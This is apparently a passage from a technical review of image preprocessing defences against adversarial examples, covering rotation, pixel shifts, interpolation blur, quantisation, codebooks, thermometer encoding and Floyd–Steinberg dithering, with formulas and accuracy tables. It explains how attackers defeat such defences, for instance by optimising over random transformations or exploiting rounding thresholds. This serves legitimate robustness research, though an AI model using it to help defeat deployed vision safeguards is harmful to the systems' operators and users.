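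A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is the same as a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. The version of DINOv2 that Belousov and colleagues defended uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The image can therefore line up with the patch grid in 196 ways, and an ordinary attack fits its perturbation to one of them. After a one-pixel shift, every patch loses one row or column of pixels to its neighbour, and its remaining 182 pixels are multiplied by the weights meant for the pixels beside them.

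Shifting an image by a whole patch width leaves the contents of the patches intact but changes their positions. Most vision transformers add an encoding of the patch's position to each token, so even this shift can change the result. In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding (2023) attributes these models' sensitivity to small shifts to patches, positional encodings and a form of attention that skips some tokens. The accuracy of Twins, one such model, fell from 80.57% to 62.40% when the images were shifted by a few pixels.

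More recently, Michaeli and Soudry tested two sizes of the transformer XCiT on ImageNet. They used cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side return on the other, so the images lost no content. A random shift by whole pixels changed the predicted label of about 16% of the images for the smaller model and 9% for the larger one. When an attacker could choose the worst shift from a grid, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller model and from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger one.

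Researchers are trying to remove this sensitivity, which would also remove the defence. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, redesigned four transformers so that shifts never changed their labels. Michaeli and Soudry obtained the same result for whole-pixel cyclic shifts with an earlier method that chooses the sampling positions based on the image. A model using this method always gives an image and its shifted version the same scores, so any perturbation that fools it will still work after every such shift.

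### The blur hidden in interpolation

A rotated pixel seldom lands exactly on the pixel grid, so software has to estimate the values between pixels. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. Along one axis, a new pixel that lies a fraction a of the way between two old ones receives

$$(1-a)\,x_n + a\,x_{n+1}$$

This is a small blur. It multiplies the power of a striped pattern, which is the square of its contrast, by

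$$1 - 4a(1-a)\sin^2(\pi f)$$

For the finest stripes, f = 0.5 and the factor becomes (1 − 2a)². The stripes keep all their power when a = 0 and vanish when a = ½, where each new pixel averages one light and one dark value. The offset varies across a rotated image. At 1° it changes by a full pixel about every 57 pixels, so the finest stripes fade and return about four times across a 224-pixel image.

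If all offsets are equally likely, the average factor is

$$\int_0^1 (1-2a)^2\,da = \frac{1}{3}$$

A checkerboard keeps a ninth of its power, because it alternates along both axes and the blur along each axis cuts the power to a third. Stripes that repeat every four pixels keep two-thirds of their power, and those that repeat every eight keep 90%. An unstructured perturbation keeps two-thirds of its amplitude, compared with 28% under a blur with σ = 1. The hidden blur is thus much milder than the blurs defenders apply on purpose, but it weakens the same fine patterns.

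An ordinary rotation both misaligns and smooths a perturbation, so testing with one can't show which effect defeated the attack. Horizontal and vertical flips, turns by 90° and shifts by whole pixels provide a control because they only rearrange pixels, without weakening any pattern that stays in the frame. If one of them restores the correct label, smoothing cannot be the reason. When Belousov and colleagues attacked DINOv2 with PGD, a horizontal flip restored the correct label for nearly a third of the test images, so misalignment alone can defeat an attack on a current model.

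### Random resizing and padding

The best-known defence of this kind changes the image's size and position rather than its angle. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a black frame of 331 pixels. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Guo, Rana and colleagues averaged a model's predictions over random crops for a similar reason.

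Xie and colleagues chose 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. With the defence switched on, the networks still classified 97.3% to 99.3% of the unattacked photographs correctly. They then computed attacks on the networks without the defence, and also ran two smaller tests on 500 photographs. In one of these, the defence shifted the image by a single pixel, and in the other it enlarged the image from 330 to 331 pixels. For the network Inception-v3, accuracy under attack was as follows:

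| Attack | Random resizing and padding | One-pixel shift | One-pixel enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2 | 65.1% | 39.6% | 56.2% |
| FGSM, budget 10 | 52.4% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 70.2% | 97.8% |

On images in the form the attacker had prepared for, accuracy was between 31% and 37% under FGSM and below 3% under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The shift in the third column, which involves no interpolation, hardly helped against FGSM but undid almost all DeepFool perturbations and most Carlini-Wagner ones.

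The enlargement did better against every attack. It moves pixels by no more than one position but needs interpolation almost everywhere, so the extra gain may come from smoothing. However, the two tests aren't directly comparable. In the shift test, the attacker had optimised each perturbation for three of the four possible positions, and the defender used the fourth. Enlargement by one pixel offers only one pattern, so the attacker had no similar set of alternatives to optimise for.

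Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between FGSM and the other attacks to overfitting. In their view, an attack with many steps fits its perturbation closely to one network and one arrangement of pixels, while a single step produces a cruder perturbation that survives changes to the image. This may be part of the explanation, but DeepFool's minimal perturbations are easy to undo even without moving any pixels. In a control test that changed only the brightness by a random amount, Inception-v3 correctly classified 79.4% of the DeepFool images but only 34.9% of those made by FGSM with a budget of 2, which is about the same as with no defence. The DeepFool results are therefore weak evidence about misalignment, and Xie and colleagues did not test PGD.

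In the 2017 NeurIPS competition, they placed the method in front of an adversarially trained network and came second among 107 teams. They scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the network alone. Their entry also flipped half of the images and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns.

Xie and colleagues also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. They thought it computationally impossible to prepare for all 12,528 patterns, so they optimised perturbations for 21 representative ones. On 500 images attacked this way, the accuracy of Inception-v3 fell to 81.3% for DeepFool, 62.9% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 41.2% for FGSM with a budget of 2. However, an attacker does not need to cover every pattern, because it is usually enough to optimise for the average over random draws, a method known as expectation over transformation. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that such attacks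 reduce accuracy to close to zero for BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations.

Attack designers also borrowed random resizing and padding from the defences. They applied it to the image before each gradient computation, which produced perturbations that transfer better to other models. SIA's random transformations include flips and rotations, so its perturbations are less closely fitted to one alignment.

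### Printed signs and smoother perturbations

A camera also changes the alignment between a perturbation and the pixel grid. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether attacks on stop signs would still work when the signs were seen from a moving car. They photographed signs from a car, perturbed the images, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They computed some perturbations against the object detector YOLO and others against a separate traffic-sign classifier, but used YOLO to recognise the signs in every case. The L-BFGS attack uses a general-purpose optimiser to search for a small perturbation.

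| Attack | Computed against | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Detector | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative FGSM | Detector | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | Detector | 51% | 93% |
| FGSM | Classifier | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative FGSM | Classifier | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS | Classifier | 90% | 100% |

Five of the six attacks did worse from farther away. At three times the distance, a sign is a third as many pixels wide, so the camera averages neighbouring parts of the perturbation and places the result on a coarser grid. The test therefore combines smoothing with misalignment. The exception was FGSM against the classifier, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the coarser patterns that this network produced, which remained visible from a distance when finer ones had disappeared.

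The samples were small. From 1.5 metres, YOLO recognised only 28 of the 100 unattacked signs in the first group and nine of the 30 in the second, so the 22% for FGSM is two signs out of nine. Lu and colleagues also report that a network correctly classified most pictures of perturbed signs taken from different distances and angles. They concluded that a car would misread such a sign only from a narrow range of distances, but left open whether someone could design a perturbation that works from most viewpoints. Expectation over transformation soon provided a way to design one.

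An attack can also make perturbations more resistant to rotation without using rotation itself. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) added random noise to an image 20 times, computed the gradient for each noisy copy and followed the average. They argue that a network's gradient fluctuates strongly between almost identical images, and that these fluctuations are of little use against other networks. They computed perturbations with a budget of 15 on DenseNet-121 and measured destruction rates on ResNet-34. Perturbations computed from averaged gradients survived rotation, blur, noise and JPEG compression much better than ordinary ones, although the attack used only noise.

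### Errors that rotations and shifts cause by themselves

A rotation can also make a model misclassify a photograph it would otherwise get right. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 24 pixels. Its accuracy was 76.0% on unaltered photographs, 67.9% after a random rotation, 73.2% after a random shift, and 63.4% after both. A defender who drew the angle and shift at random from the same ranges would lose the same amount of accuracy, on average, on photographs that had not been attacked.

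Worst-case accuracy is much lower. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles with 25 shifts for each photograph and counted it as correct only if the network got all 775 versions right. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 31.4%, and a similar search on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 2.8%. With ten random combinations per photograph, under the same rule, ImageNet accuracy was 47.8%. So if a defender chose random rotations and shifts from such wide ranges, an attacker who could submit the same photograph ten times would often get a wrong answer without computing any perturbation.

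These errors occur even when no part of the image leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues placed the photographs on a larger black canvas to prevent cropping and trained networks on these images. The ResNet-50's accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 46.6% under random transformations and to 15.4% in the full search. A defender could not prevent the errors by avoiding large angles either, because for many photographs the angles that caused errors were scattered over the range, with correct answers between them.

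This scattering makes the worst angle hard to find with gradients. An attack that followed the gradient with respect to the angle and the shift for 200 steps left accuracy at 63.1%, and was much weaker than ten random guesses. Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang had the same difficulty with several other transformations in *Beyond Lp Norms*, so they tried 50 random settings per image. Over 24 transformations, including rotation, shifts, blur and simulated weather, the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained without such variations fell from 68.4% to 21.4%. Only attackers who choose the rotation themselves face this difficulty. When the defender chooses it, the attacker optimises pixel values and can easily compute gradients through bilinear interpolation.

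Current models are still sensitive to rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the features that four image encoders compute from a picture and from its rotated version. The similarity fell for all four as the angle grew, most steeply for DINOv2 and less for SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. By the argument above, rotation should disturb perturbations against DINOv2 the most, but it also changes DINOv2's features for unattacked pictures the most.

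Even operations without interpolation can do harm. *What DINO saw* (2026) transformed images, computed DINOv2's features, turned the features back to the original orientation and used them to label each part of the picture. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.762 for unaltered images, 0.476 after a vertical flip and 0.456 after a 90° turn. A cyclic shift left it almost unchanged at 0.760. The shift presumably moved the image by whole patches, because features computed patch by patch can't otherwise return exactly to their places. Moving whole patches leaves their contents the same.

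Training can reduce the errors. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. On ImageNet, this kept accuracy on unaltered photographs at 76.1% and raised it from 63.4% to 73.2% under random transformations and from 31.4% to 52.8% in the full search. Simply adding random rotations and shifts to the training images reached only 32.9% in the search and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points.

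Adversarial training against pixel perturbations did not help in the same way. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored only 6.0% in the full search. Engstrom and colleagues also applied PGD perturbations to images they had already rotated and shifted, and found that the accuracy losses from the two attacks roughly added up. A defender who rotates every input may therefore make such an attack more effective, since an image that arrives rotated by 30° ends up at 45° if the defence turns it another 15° in the same direction.

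## How quantisation rounds perturbations away or enlarges them

Quantisation replaces each pixel value with the nearest of K permitted levels, independently of the other pixels. A small perturbation disappears if the value still rounds to the same level. Otherwise, it grows to the full distance between two adjacent levels.

### Levels, steps and thresholds

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, K evenly spaced levels lie a step Δ apart, and the quantiser is

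$$Q(x) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{255}{K-1}$$

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, describe the same operation in bits. A value stored in b bits can take K = 2^b levels. Their code scales pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, multiplies them by 2^b − 1, rounds to whole numbers and divides by 2^b − 1. On the 0–255 scale, three bits give eight levels about 36.4 apart: 0, 36.4, 72.9, 109.3 and so on. Rounding switches from one level to the next at thresholds halfway between them, at 18.2, 54.6, 91.1, 127.5 and so on.

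K doesn't have to be a power of two. Belousov and colleagues tested values from 2 to 20. With K = 3, each colour channel can only be 0, 127.5 or 255.

### How many pixels cross a threshold

Under 3-bit quantisation, a pixel value of 100 rounds to 109.3. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 3 can raise the value to 103, but this also rounds to 109.3, so quantisation removes the perturbation. If the attacker raises a value of 126 to 129, the rounded value rises from 109.3 to 145.7, so quantisation enlarges the change from 3 to 36.4.

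An upward change of ε crosses a threshold only if the original value lies less than ε below it, and the same holds in reverse for a downward change. If pixel values fall evenly across each step, and ε is smaller than Δ, the share that cross is

$$p = \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta} = \frac{3}{36.4} \approx 8.2\%$$

The other 92% lose their perturbation. Each value that crosses moves by a full step, so the average change and the mean squared change are

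$$p\,\Delta = \varepsilon = 3, \qquad p\,\Delta^2 = \varepsilon\Delta \approx 109$$

Before quantisation, the average change was also 3, but the mean squared change was only 9. Quantisation turned a dense, faint perturbation into a sparse, strong one. The PSNR between the original and attacked images falls from 38.6 dB before quantisation to 27.7 dB after both are quantised.

| Bits | Levels K | Step Δ | Values that cross, ε = 3 | Mean squared change |
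|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 1 | 100% | 9 |
| 6 | 64 | 4.0 | 74% | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 8.2 | 36% | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 18% | 51 |
| 3 | 8 | 36.4 | 8.2% | 109 |
| 2 | 4 | 85 | 3.5% | 255 |
| 1 | 2 | 255 | 1.2% | 765 |

In arguing for quantisation, Xu and colleagues say that an image has far more possible values than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives an attacker more options. Rounding does reduce those options. At 3 bits and a budget of 3, only about 16% of pixel values are close enough to a rounding threshold for an attacker to change the result. But in a 224×224 colour image that is still about 24,800 values, and the attacker can move each one by twelve times the budget.

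### Why the attack may still fail

Quantisation does not protect the linear model used in the earlier sections, because it leaves the average change the same. After 3-bit quantisation, the perturbation still moves the output by 17.7, give or take about 0.15 depending on which pixels cross a rounding threshold.

A deep network isn't linear, and two things change for it. The attacker computed gradients at the original image, whereas the network now sees the rounded one, in which values have moved by up to 18 levels. As with rotation, the gradient there may point elsewhere. The perturbation has also become much rougher. It equals the original perturbation plus a random-looking deviation with a mean of zero and a variance of

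$$\varepsilon\Delta - \varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon(\Delta - \varepsilon)$$

At 3 bits and ε = 3 the typical deviation is 10 levels, more than three times the perturbation itself. If the deviations at different pixels are unrelated, a second-order approximation gives their average effect on the loss L:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon(\Delta-\varepsilon)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The second derivatives measure the curvature of the loss at the attacked image. If the attacker has found a narrow peak, they are strongly negative and the deviation lowers the loss. On a broad slope, they are close to zero and the attack still works. An attacker who averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, as Wu and colleagues did, looks for broad slopes, so quantisation should weaken the attack only slightly.

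On this account, quantisation works by adding disturbance, and removing the perturbation from most pixels does little by itself. Xu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments support this. Their basic iterative attack changed each pixel value by about one level. Rounding to 4 bits should have erased that change in about 94% of the values, yet the network classified only 4% of the attacked images correctly after rounding. With the same rounding, it correctly classified 84% of the images from one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose perturbations move images only just past the decision boundary.

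The dithering results from the first section also fit the idea that coarser steps mainly add disturbance, which should change the network's output gradually. At 20 levels the step is 13.4, more than four times the budget that Belousov and colleagues allowed, but PGD still succeeded on most images. Their examples at six levels show an intermediate stage. The network labelled one attacked photograph of a person as a bottle with 68.6% confidence, while "person" still received 28.3%.

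### Flat regions and stored images

The calculation assumes that pixel values are spread evenly across each step, but in real images they often aren't. In a patch of clear sky, nearly all the pixels have the same value. Of the 256 possible values, only 42 are close enough to one of the seven 3-bit thresholds for a change of 3 to cross it. If the sky has any of the other 214 values, quantisation removes the perturbation from the whole patch. If its value is 126, every pixel that the attacker raised jumps by 36 levels and every pixel that the attacker lowered is unchanged after quantisation, so an invisible pattern becomes a coarse speckle. Averaged over many patches, the share of pixels that cross a threshold is still about 8%, but in a single patch it is usually zero and sometimes half. When a sky brightens gradually, the perturbation survives only in bands where the brightness is close to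 a threshold.

An attacker who knows the quantisation thresholds can exploit them to enlarge a small perturbation. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example for 1-bit quantisation. The attacker sets every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The image looks uniformly grey to a person, but the quantiser turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

Quantisation can remove almost all of a perturbation when most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, as in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With two levels, the only threshold is at mid-grey, so a black pixel stays black even if the perturbation changes it by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 77 levels out of 255), a common limit for this dataset. Quantisation's early successes on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that it protects photographs.

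Ordinary 8-bit storage is also a quantiser, with Δ = 1. Every stored value is a whole number, half a level from the threshold on either side, so saving the attacked image removes any change smaller than half a level and enlarges a change of 0.6 to 1. This matters mainly for attacks that minimise the perturbation. In Xu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack produced perturbations with a typical size of 0.44 of a level, averaged over all pixel values. Storage makes little difference to an attack with a budget of 3, but if the attacker saved the image after every PGD step, the steps of 0.24 of a level in Belousov and colleagues' configuration would disappear.

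### Codebooks fitted to the data

A defender can also choose levels that suit the images. The list of permitted values is called a codebook, and the quantiser replaces each pixel with the nearest entry. For colour images, an entry is usually a full three-channel colour, so a pixel that crosses the boundary between two entries may change in all three channels at once.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, use single-pixel images to show how the choice of quantisation levels can erase the difference between two classes. One class has values near 0.6 and the other has values near 1. A quantiser with the levels 0 and 1 sends both classes to 1, while a codebook with entries at 0.6 and 1 keeps them apart. To build a codebook for a whole dataset, they took the most frequent colour in the training images, discarded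 all pixels within a set distance of it, and repeated the process with the remaining pixels.

A codebook's colours must be far enough apart that a perturbation can't move a pixel from one to another, but wider spacing leaves room for fewer colours, and there must be enough to represent the pictures. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.7% with ten colours more than 64 levels apart, and 91.3% with 300 colours more than 16 levels apart. But when colours are only 16 levels apart, the boundary between two of them is about eight levels from each, and most pixels start even closer to it.

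Chen and colleagues proved that a codebook can work if the pixels form well-separated clusters. In their idealised model, quantisation enables a base network that withstands small perturbations to withstand ones five times as large, provided the codebook is close to the true cluster centres. MNIST resembles this model, but the colours in CIFAR-10 and other photographic datasets are not clearly separated. Chen and colleagues concluded that quantisation was unlikely to help on such datasets unless the network was already robust.

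Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, objected that a single photograph may have clearly separated colours even if the dataset does not. A stop sign is mostly red and white, but a flamingo is pink, which is so close to red that one codebook for both pictures would contain poorly separated colours. They therefore computed a new codebook for each image by grouping similar colours and then dropping any colour too close to one they had already kept.

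A quantiser that adapts its threshold to each image has a proven advantage over a fixed codebook in a simple case, where the image has only two shades of grey, c₁ and c₂, at least w levels apart. The quantiser places its threshold halfway between the darkest and the lightest pixel. If the attacker changes each pixel by less than w/4, the dark pixels stay below c₁ + w/4 and the light ones above c₂ − w/4. The threshold also moves by less than w/4, so it stays between the two groups. For shades 40 levels apart, the quantiser therefore tolerates any change of up to 9 levels per pixel. A fixed codebook offers no such guarantee, because one of the shades may lie on a threshold, and a change of a single level can then move almost every pixel of that shade to the next entry.

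The proof does not extend to photographs with smooth shading, which have pixels near every boundary. The attacker can also influence the codebook, since the defender computes it from the attacked image. To limit this, Feng and colleagues blur the image before quantising it, strongly in even areas and weakly at edges. Blurring weakens the perturbation before rounding, so fewer values cross a threshold. With σ = 1 and an unstructured perturbation of 3 levels, the share that crosses a 3-bit threshold drops from 8% to about 2%.

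### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, which Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed in *Thermometer Encoding*, also quantises each pixel value, but the network receives a row of zeros and ones, with one digit for each level, instead of a single number. Wiyatno and colleagues give an example with ten levels. A value of 0.72 belongs to the eighth level and has the code 0000000111. A perturbation that moves it to 0.75 has no effect because the code stays the same. At 0.81 the value reaches the ninth level and the code becomes 0000000011. The codes differ in more digits the further apart the levels are.

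Thermometer encoding is meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. The first layer of a network normally multiplies a pixel value by one weight, so the pixel's contribution grows in proportion to its value. With a thermometer code, the first layer has a separate weight for each digit, so its response can rise at one level and fall at the next.

As with plain rounding, a perturbation changes a value's thermometer code only if it moves the value into another level. Ten levels are 25.5 apart on the 0–255 scale, so a perturbation budget of 3 changes the code of about 12% of the values if they fall evenly across the levels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that thermometer encoding has limited value by itself once the attacker takes it into account. The encoding also changes the network's input layer and so requires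 retraining, which means it can't be used with foundation models whose weights are frozen.

### Floyd–Steinberg dithering

Plain rounding discards the difference between the old and new values. Dithering rounds pixels so that these differences cancel over a small area. The simplest version compares each pixel with a random threshold. A value a quarter of the way from one level to the next then has a one-in-four chance of rounding up, so the average over many such pixels stays close to the original value. Random thresholds also make the even-spread calculation hold everywhere, including flat areas.

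Floyd–Steinberg dithering has no random element. It passes the rounding error of each pixel on to neighbours that the algorithm has yet to process. Lo and Patel (2021), in *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples*, used the original two-level version as a defence, and Belousov and colleagues extended it to K levels. The algorithm goes through each colour channel separately, from left to right and from top to bottom. At every pixel it does the following:

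1. It takes the pixel's value, including any errors already added to it, and rounds this to the nearest level.
2. It subtracts the rounded value from the unrounded one to get the error.
3. It adds 7/16 of the error to the pixel on the right, 3/16 to the pixel below and to the left, 5/16 to the pixel directly below, and 1/16 to the pixel below and to the right.

If a grey area has the value 64 and the only levels are 0 and 255, plain rounding turns the whole area black. With dithering, the first pixel also becomes 0, but this leaves an error of 64, of which 28 goes to the right, 12 below left, 20 below and 4 below right. The next pixel starts from 64 + 28 = 92, also becomes 0 and passes on a larger error. Eventually the accumulated errors push a pixel past 127.5. It turns white, and its large negative error lowers its neighbours' values. About a quarter of the pixels in the area end up white,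 so the average brightness stays close to 64.

If r(i, j) is the rounding error in column i and row j, the final image differs from the input by

$$\tfrac{7}{16}r(i{-}1,j) + \tfrac{1}{16}r(i{-}1,j{-}1) + \tfrac{5}{16}r(i,j{-}1) + \tfrac{3}{16}r(i{+}1,j{-}1) - r(i,j)$$

This is a weighted average of four neighbouring errors minus the pixel's own error. The weights add up to 1, so the parts of the error that vary slowly across the image nearly cancel. Stripes in the error that repeat every 16 pixels keep only 13% of their amplitude if they are vertical and 22% if they are horizontal. The finest vertical stripes, which repeat every two pixels, grow to 138%. Dithering therefore moves the error into fine patterns without reducing its total.

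A perturbation is part of the input, so dithering preserves its local averages too. If an attacker brightens a whole patch of sky by 3 levels, plain 3-bit rounding erases the change for about 92% of possible sky values. With dithering, a few more pixels in the patch round up, so the patch stays 3 levels brighter on average. Dithering therefore removes less of a slowly varying perturbation in flat areas than plain rounding does.

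Error diffusion disturbs fine perturbations much more. If a change of one level tips a pixel over a threshold, the pixel's error changes by almost a full step. With K = 3, that is about 127 levels, of which 56 go to the pixel on the right, which may then round differently too. A tiny perturbation can therefore rearrange the dots across a large area below and to the right while barely affecting the average. Belousov and colleagues argue that error diffusion breaks up the locally coherent patterns that gradient attacks rely on, whereas plain rounding preserves more of them. At K = 3, dithering did about eight percentage points better than plain rounding under PGD, but it was already six points better on clean images, so most of the advantage seems to come from better image quality.

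### Blurring a dithered image

Belousov and colleagues often blur the image after dithering it, using a 9×9 kernel with σ = 3, which acts roughly like a complete Gaussian with σ = 2.2. Both steps discard detail, but the blur also recovers intermediate shades, which dithering represents by the density of the dots. In the grey area above, each blurred pixel is a weighted average of 81 pixels, about a quarter of them white, so its value is near 64.

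The blur also removes most of the rounding error, because dithering moves it into the fine patterns that a blur suppresses best. If the rounding errors at different pixels were unrelated, this kernel would reduce them to 12% of their amplitude without error diffusion and to just under 3% with it. At K = 3, the typical rounding error is about 37 levels, of which about one remains after the blur. At K = 2, about two levels remain. The result is close to a blurred copy of the original image before quantisation, so it lacks edges and textures finer than the blur.

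The same steps apply to the attacked image. Dithering preserves the local averages of the picture and the perturbation together, and the blur recovers both:

$$\text{blur}\big(\text{dither}(x+\delta)\big) \approx \text{blur}(x) + \text{blur}(\delta)$$

A fine perturbation should therefore mostly disappear, as it would under the blur alone. For example, an unstructured perturbation of 3 levels shrinks to about 0.4 levels. A slowly varying perturbation should reappear with the picture. Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 67% of their contrast under this kernel, so stripes of 3 levels end up at 2 levels, regardless of how the dithering changed them before the blur.

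Dithering before the blur would not affect accuracy if the blur removed all the rounding error. Belousov and colleagues found almost no difference for K = 8 and above, but at K = 3, accuracy under SIA was about ten points higher with dithering and blur than with blur alone. More rounding error survives the blur when there are fewer levels. At K = 3, about one level of smooth noise is left, which may be enough to disrupt a perturbation that the blur has already weakened. Belousov and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the coarse levels disrupting the perturbation itself. Adding one level of smooth random noise to a blurred image, without dithering, would help distinguish these explanations.

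## What each operation costs in image quality

A preprocessing defence alters every image, and most images that reach a working model are not adversarial, so the defence mostly degrades ordinary pictures. Blur mainly damages edges and fine detail, rotation cuts off corners, and quantisation spoils smooth shading. PSNR and SSIM weight these kinds of damage very differently, so they can rank the same images differently. Their rankings can also disagree with a person's judgement and with what a network can still recognise.

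### Edges and small text under blur

Suppose a 224-pixel image is dark on the left and 100 levels brighter on the right, with a sharp vertical edge between the halves. For a pixel next to the edge, a blur with σ = 1 takes 30% of the weight from the other side, so the pixel changes by 30 levels. The next pixel changes by about 6 levels and the one after that by less than half a level. Everything else stays the same. The mean squared error over a row of 224 pixels is

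$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{2\,(30^2 + 5.8^2 + 0.4^2)}{224} \approx 8.3$$

and the PSNR is 38.9 dB. This is slightly better than the 38.6 dB of a perturbation of 3 levels per pixel, which is hard to see, yet the edge is clearly softer. PSNR averages the damage over the whole picture, most of which the blur left alone. With σ = 2, the score falls to 35.1 dB.

Gaussian blur degrades small text most because its strokes and gaps are only a few pixels wide. A line one pixel wide keeps 40% of its contrast at σ = 1 pixel and 20% at σ = 2. A capital E ten pixels tall has three bars and two gaps, each two pixels high, so the pattern repeats every four pixels. Stripes this fine keep 29% of their contrast at σ = 1 and less than 1% at σ = 2, so the bars and gaps merge into grey. When Belousov and colleagues blurred images for PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, its accuracy dropped by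 16 points on questions with numerical answers but only 5 points on yes/no questions.

### Lost corners and resampling under rotation

Rotating a square image crops its corners and leaves four empty triangles inside the frame, usually filled with black. The triangles cover 4% of the frame at 5° and 10% at 15°, and their borders are strong edges that were not in the original image.

A defender can avoid the triangles by cropping. If the image has sides of length 1 and the crop has sides of length s, the corner of the crop lies s/2 to the side of the centre and s/2 above it. Measured along the tilted sides of the image, this corner is (s/2)(cos θ + sin θ) from the centre, and it must not be farther away than ½. The largest upright square without blank corners therefore has the side

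$$s = \frac{1}{\cos\theta + \sin\theta}$$

Rotating a square image leaves black triangles in the corners. The defender can remove them by cropping to the largest upright square that fits inside the rotated picture, which is 92% of the original width at 5° and 82% at 15°. The crop keeps 85% of the image's area at 5° and only two-thirds at 15°, so anything near the border may be lost. Alternatively, the defender can place the whole rotated picture on a larger canvas and shrink it to the model's input size. This keeps all the content but reduces it to the same 92% or 82% of its former width, and the black triangles get bigger.

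If the defender enlarges a crop or turns the picture back, the software has to interpolate again, which adds more blur. Stripes that repeat every four pixels keep two-thirds of their power after one rotation and about 44% after two.

### Aligning a rotated image before comparing it

PSNR compares each pixel with the one at the same position in the other image. If the picture with the vertical edge moves sideways by one pixel, the edge stays sharp, but one pixel in each row differs by 100 levels. The mean squared error is 100²/224, or about 45, and the PSNR is 31.6 dB. The blur with σ = 1 damaged the edge, yet its PSNR was 7 dB higher.

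Rotation makes the mismatch larger. A 5° rotation moves the edge by about ten pixels at the top and bottom of the image and lowers PSNR to 24.7 dB, even with the corners excluded. If the blank triangles in the corners replace mid-grey areas with black, they alone limit PSNR to 20 dB.

*Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) reports that viewers were not sensitive to small shifts between two images, whereas PSNR is affected by a misalignment of a single pixel. The judgements of MS-SSIM, which applies SSIM at several scales, and LPIPS, which compares features inside a neural network, also changed after a one-pixel shift. *Elastic3D* (2025) found that both PSNR and SSIM fell quickly as an image was shifted sideways, although the texture was unchanged. *How to Evaluate Semantic Communications for Images with ViTScore Metric?* (2023) lists rotation and shifts among the changes that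 SSIM cannot assess properly.

Gubanov, Illarionova and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *HAPS* with microscope images of neighbouring tissue slices, which never line up exactly. A pathologist rated the similarity of 522 pairs. On the test set, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.41 for PSNR, 0.35 for SSIM and 0.54 for a measure based on a network trained on tissue images. The two slices in each pair also had different stains, so misalignment explains only part of the disagreement.

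To score rotation fairly, the evaluator should rotate the output back by the known angle and compare only the area that both images contain. *CAR-Net* (2025), which removes rotational motion blur, computes PSNR and SSIM only inside the largest circle that fits in the image, because its processing can leave the corners undefined. The same circle works for any rotation angle because it stays within the frame, and it covers 79% of a square image. Rotating the image back adds a second interpolation, so the aligned score slightly overstates the damage. The score also leaves out any accuracy the network loses because the picture is tilted, which only a test on rotated clean images can measure.

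### False contours and rounding noise

Quantisation leaves edges in place but breaks smooth shading into flat bands. With 3-bit rounding, a sky that brightens steadily from 100 to 200 across the image becomes three uniform bands with the values 109, 146 and 182. The borders between them, called false contours, are jumps of about 36 levels where the original had no edge, and human vision exaggerates the contrast along them.

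The average size of the error follows from the step Δ between levels. If pixel values fall evenly across each step, the rounding error e is equally likely to take any value from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, and its mean square is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

Since Δ = 255/(K − 1), the image's own content drops out of the PSNR:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{12\cdot 255^2}{\Delta^2} = 20\log_{10}(K-1) + 10.8$$

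| Bits | Step Δ | Mean squared error | Predicted PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 46.8 dB |
| 5 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 40.6 dB |
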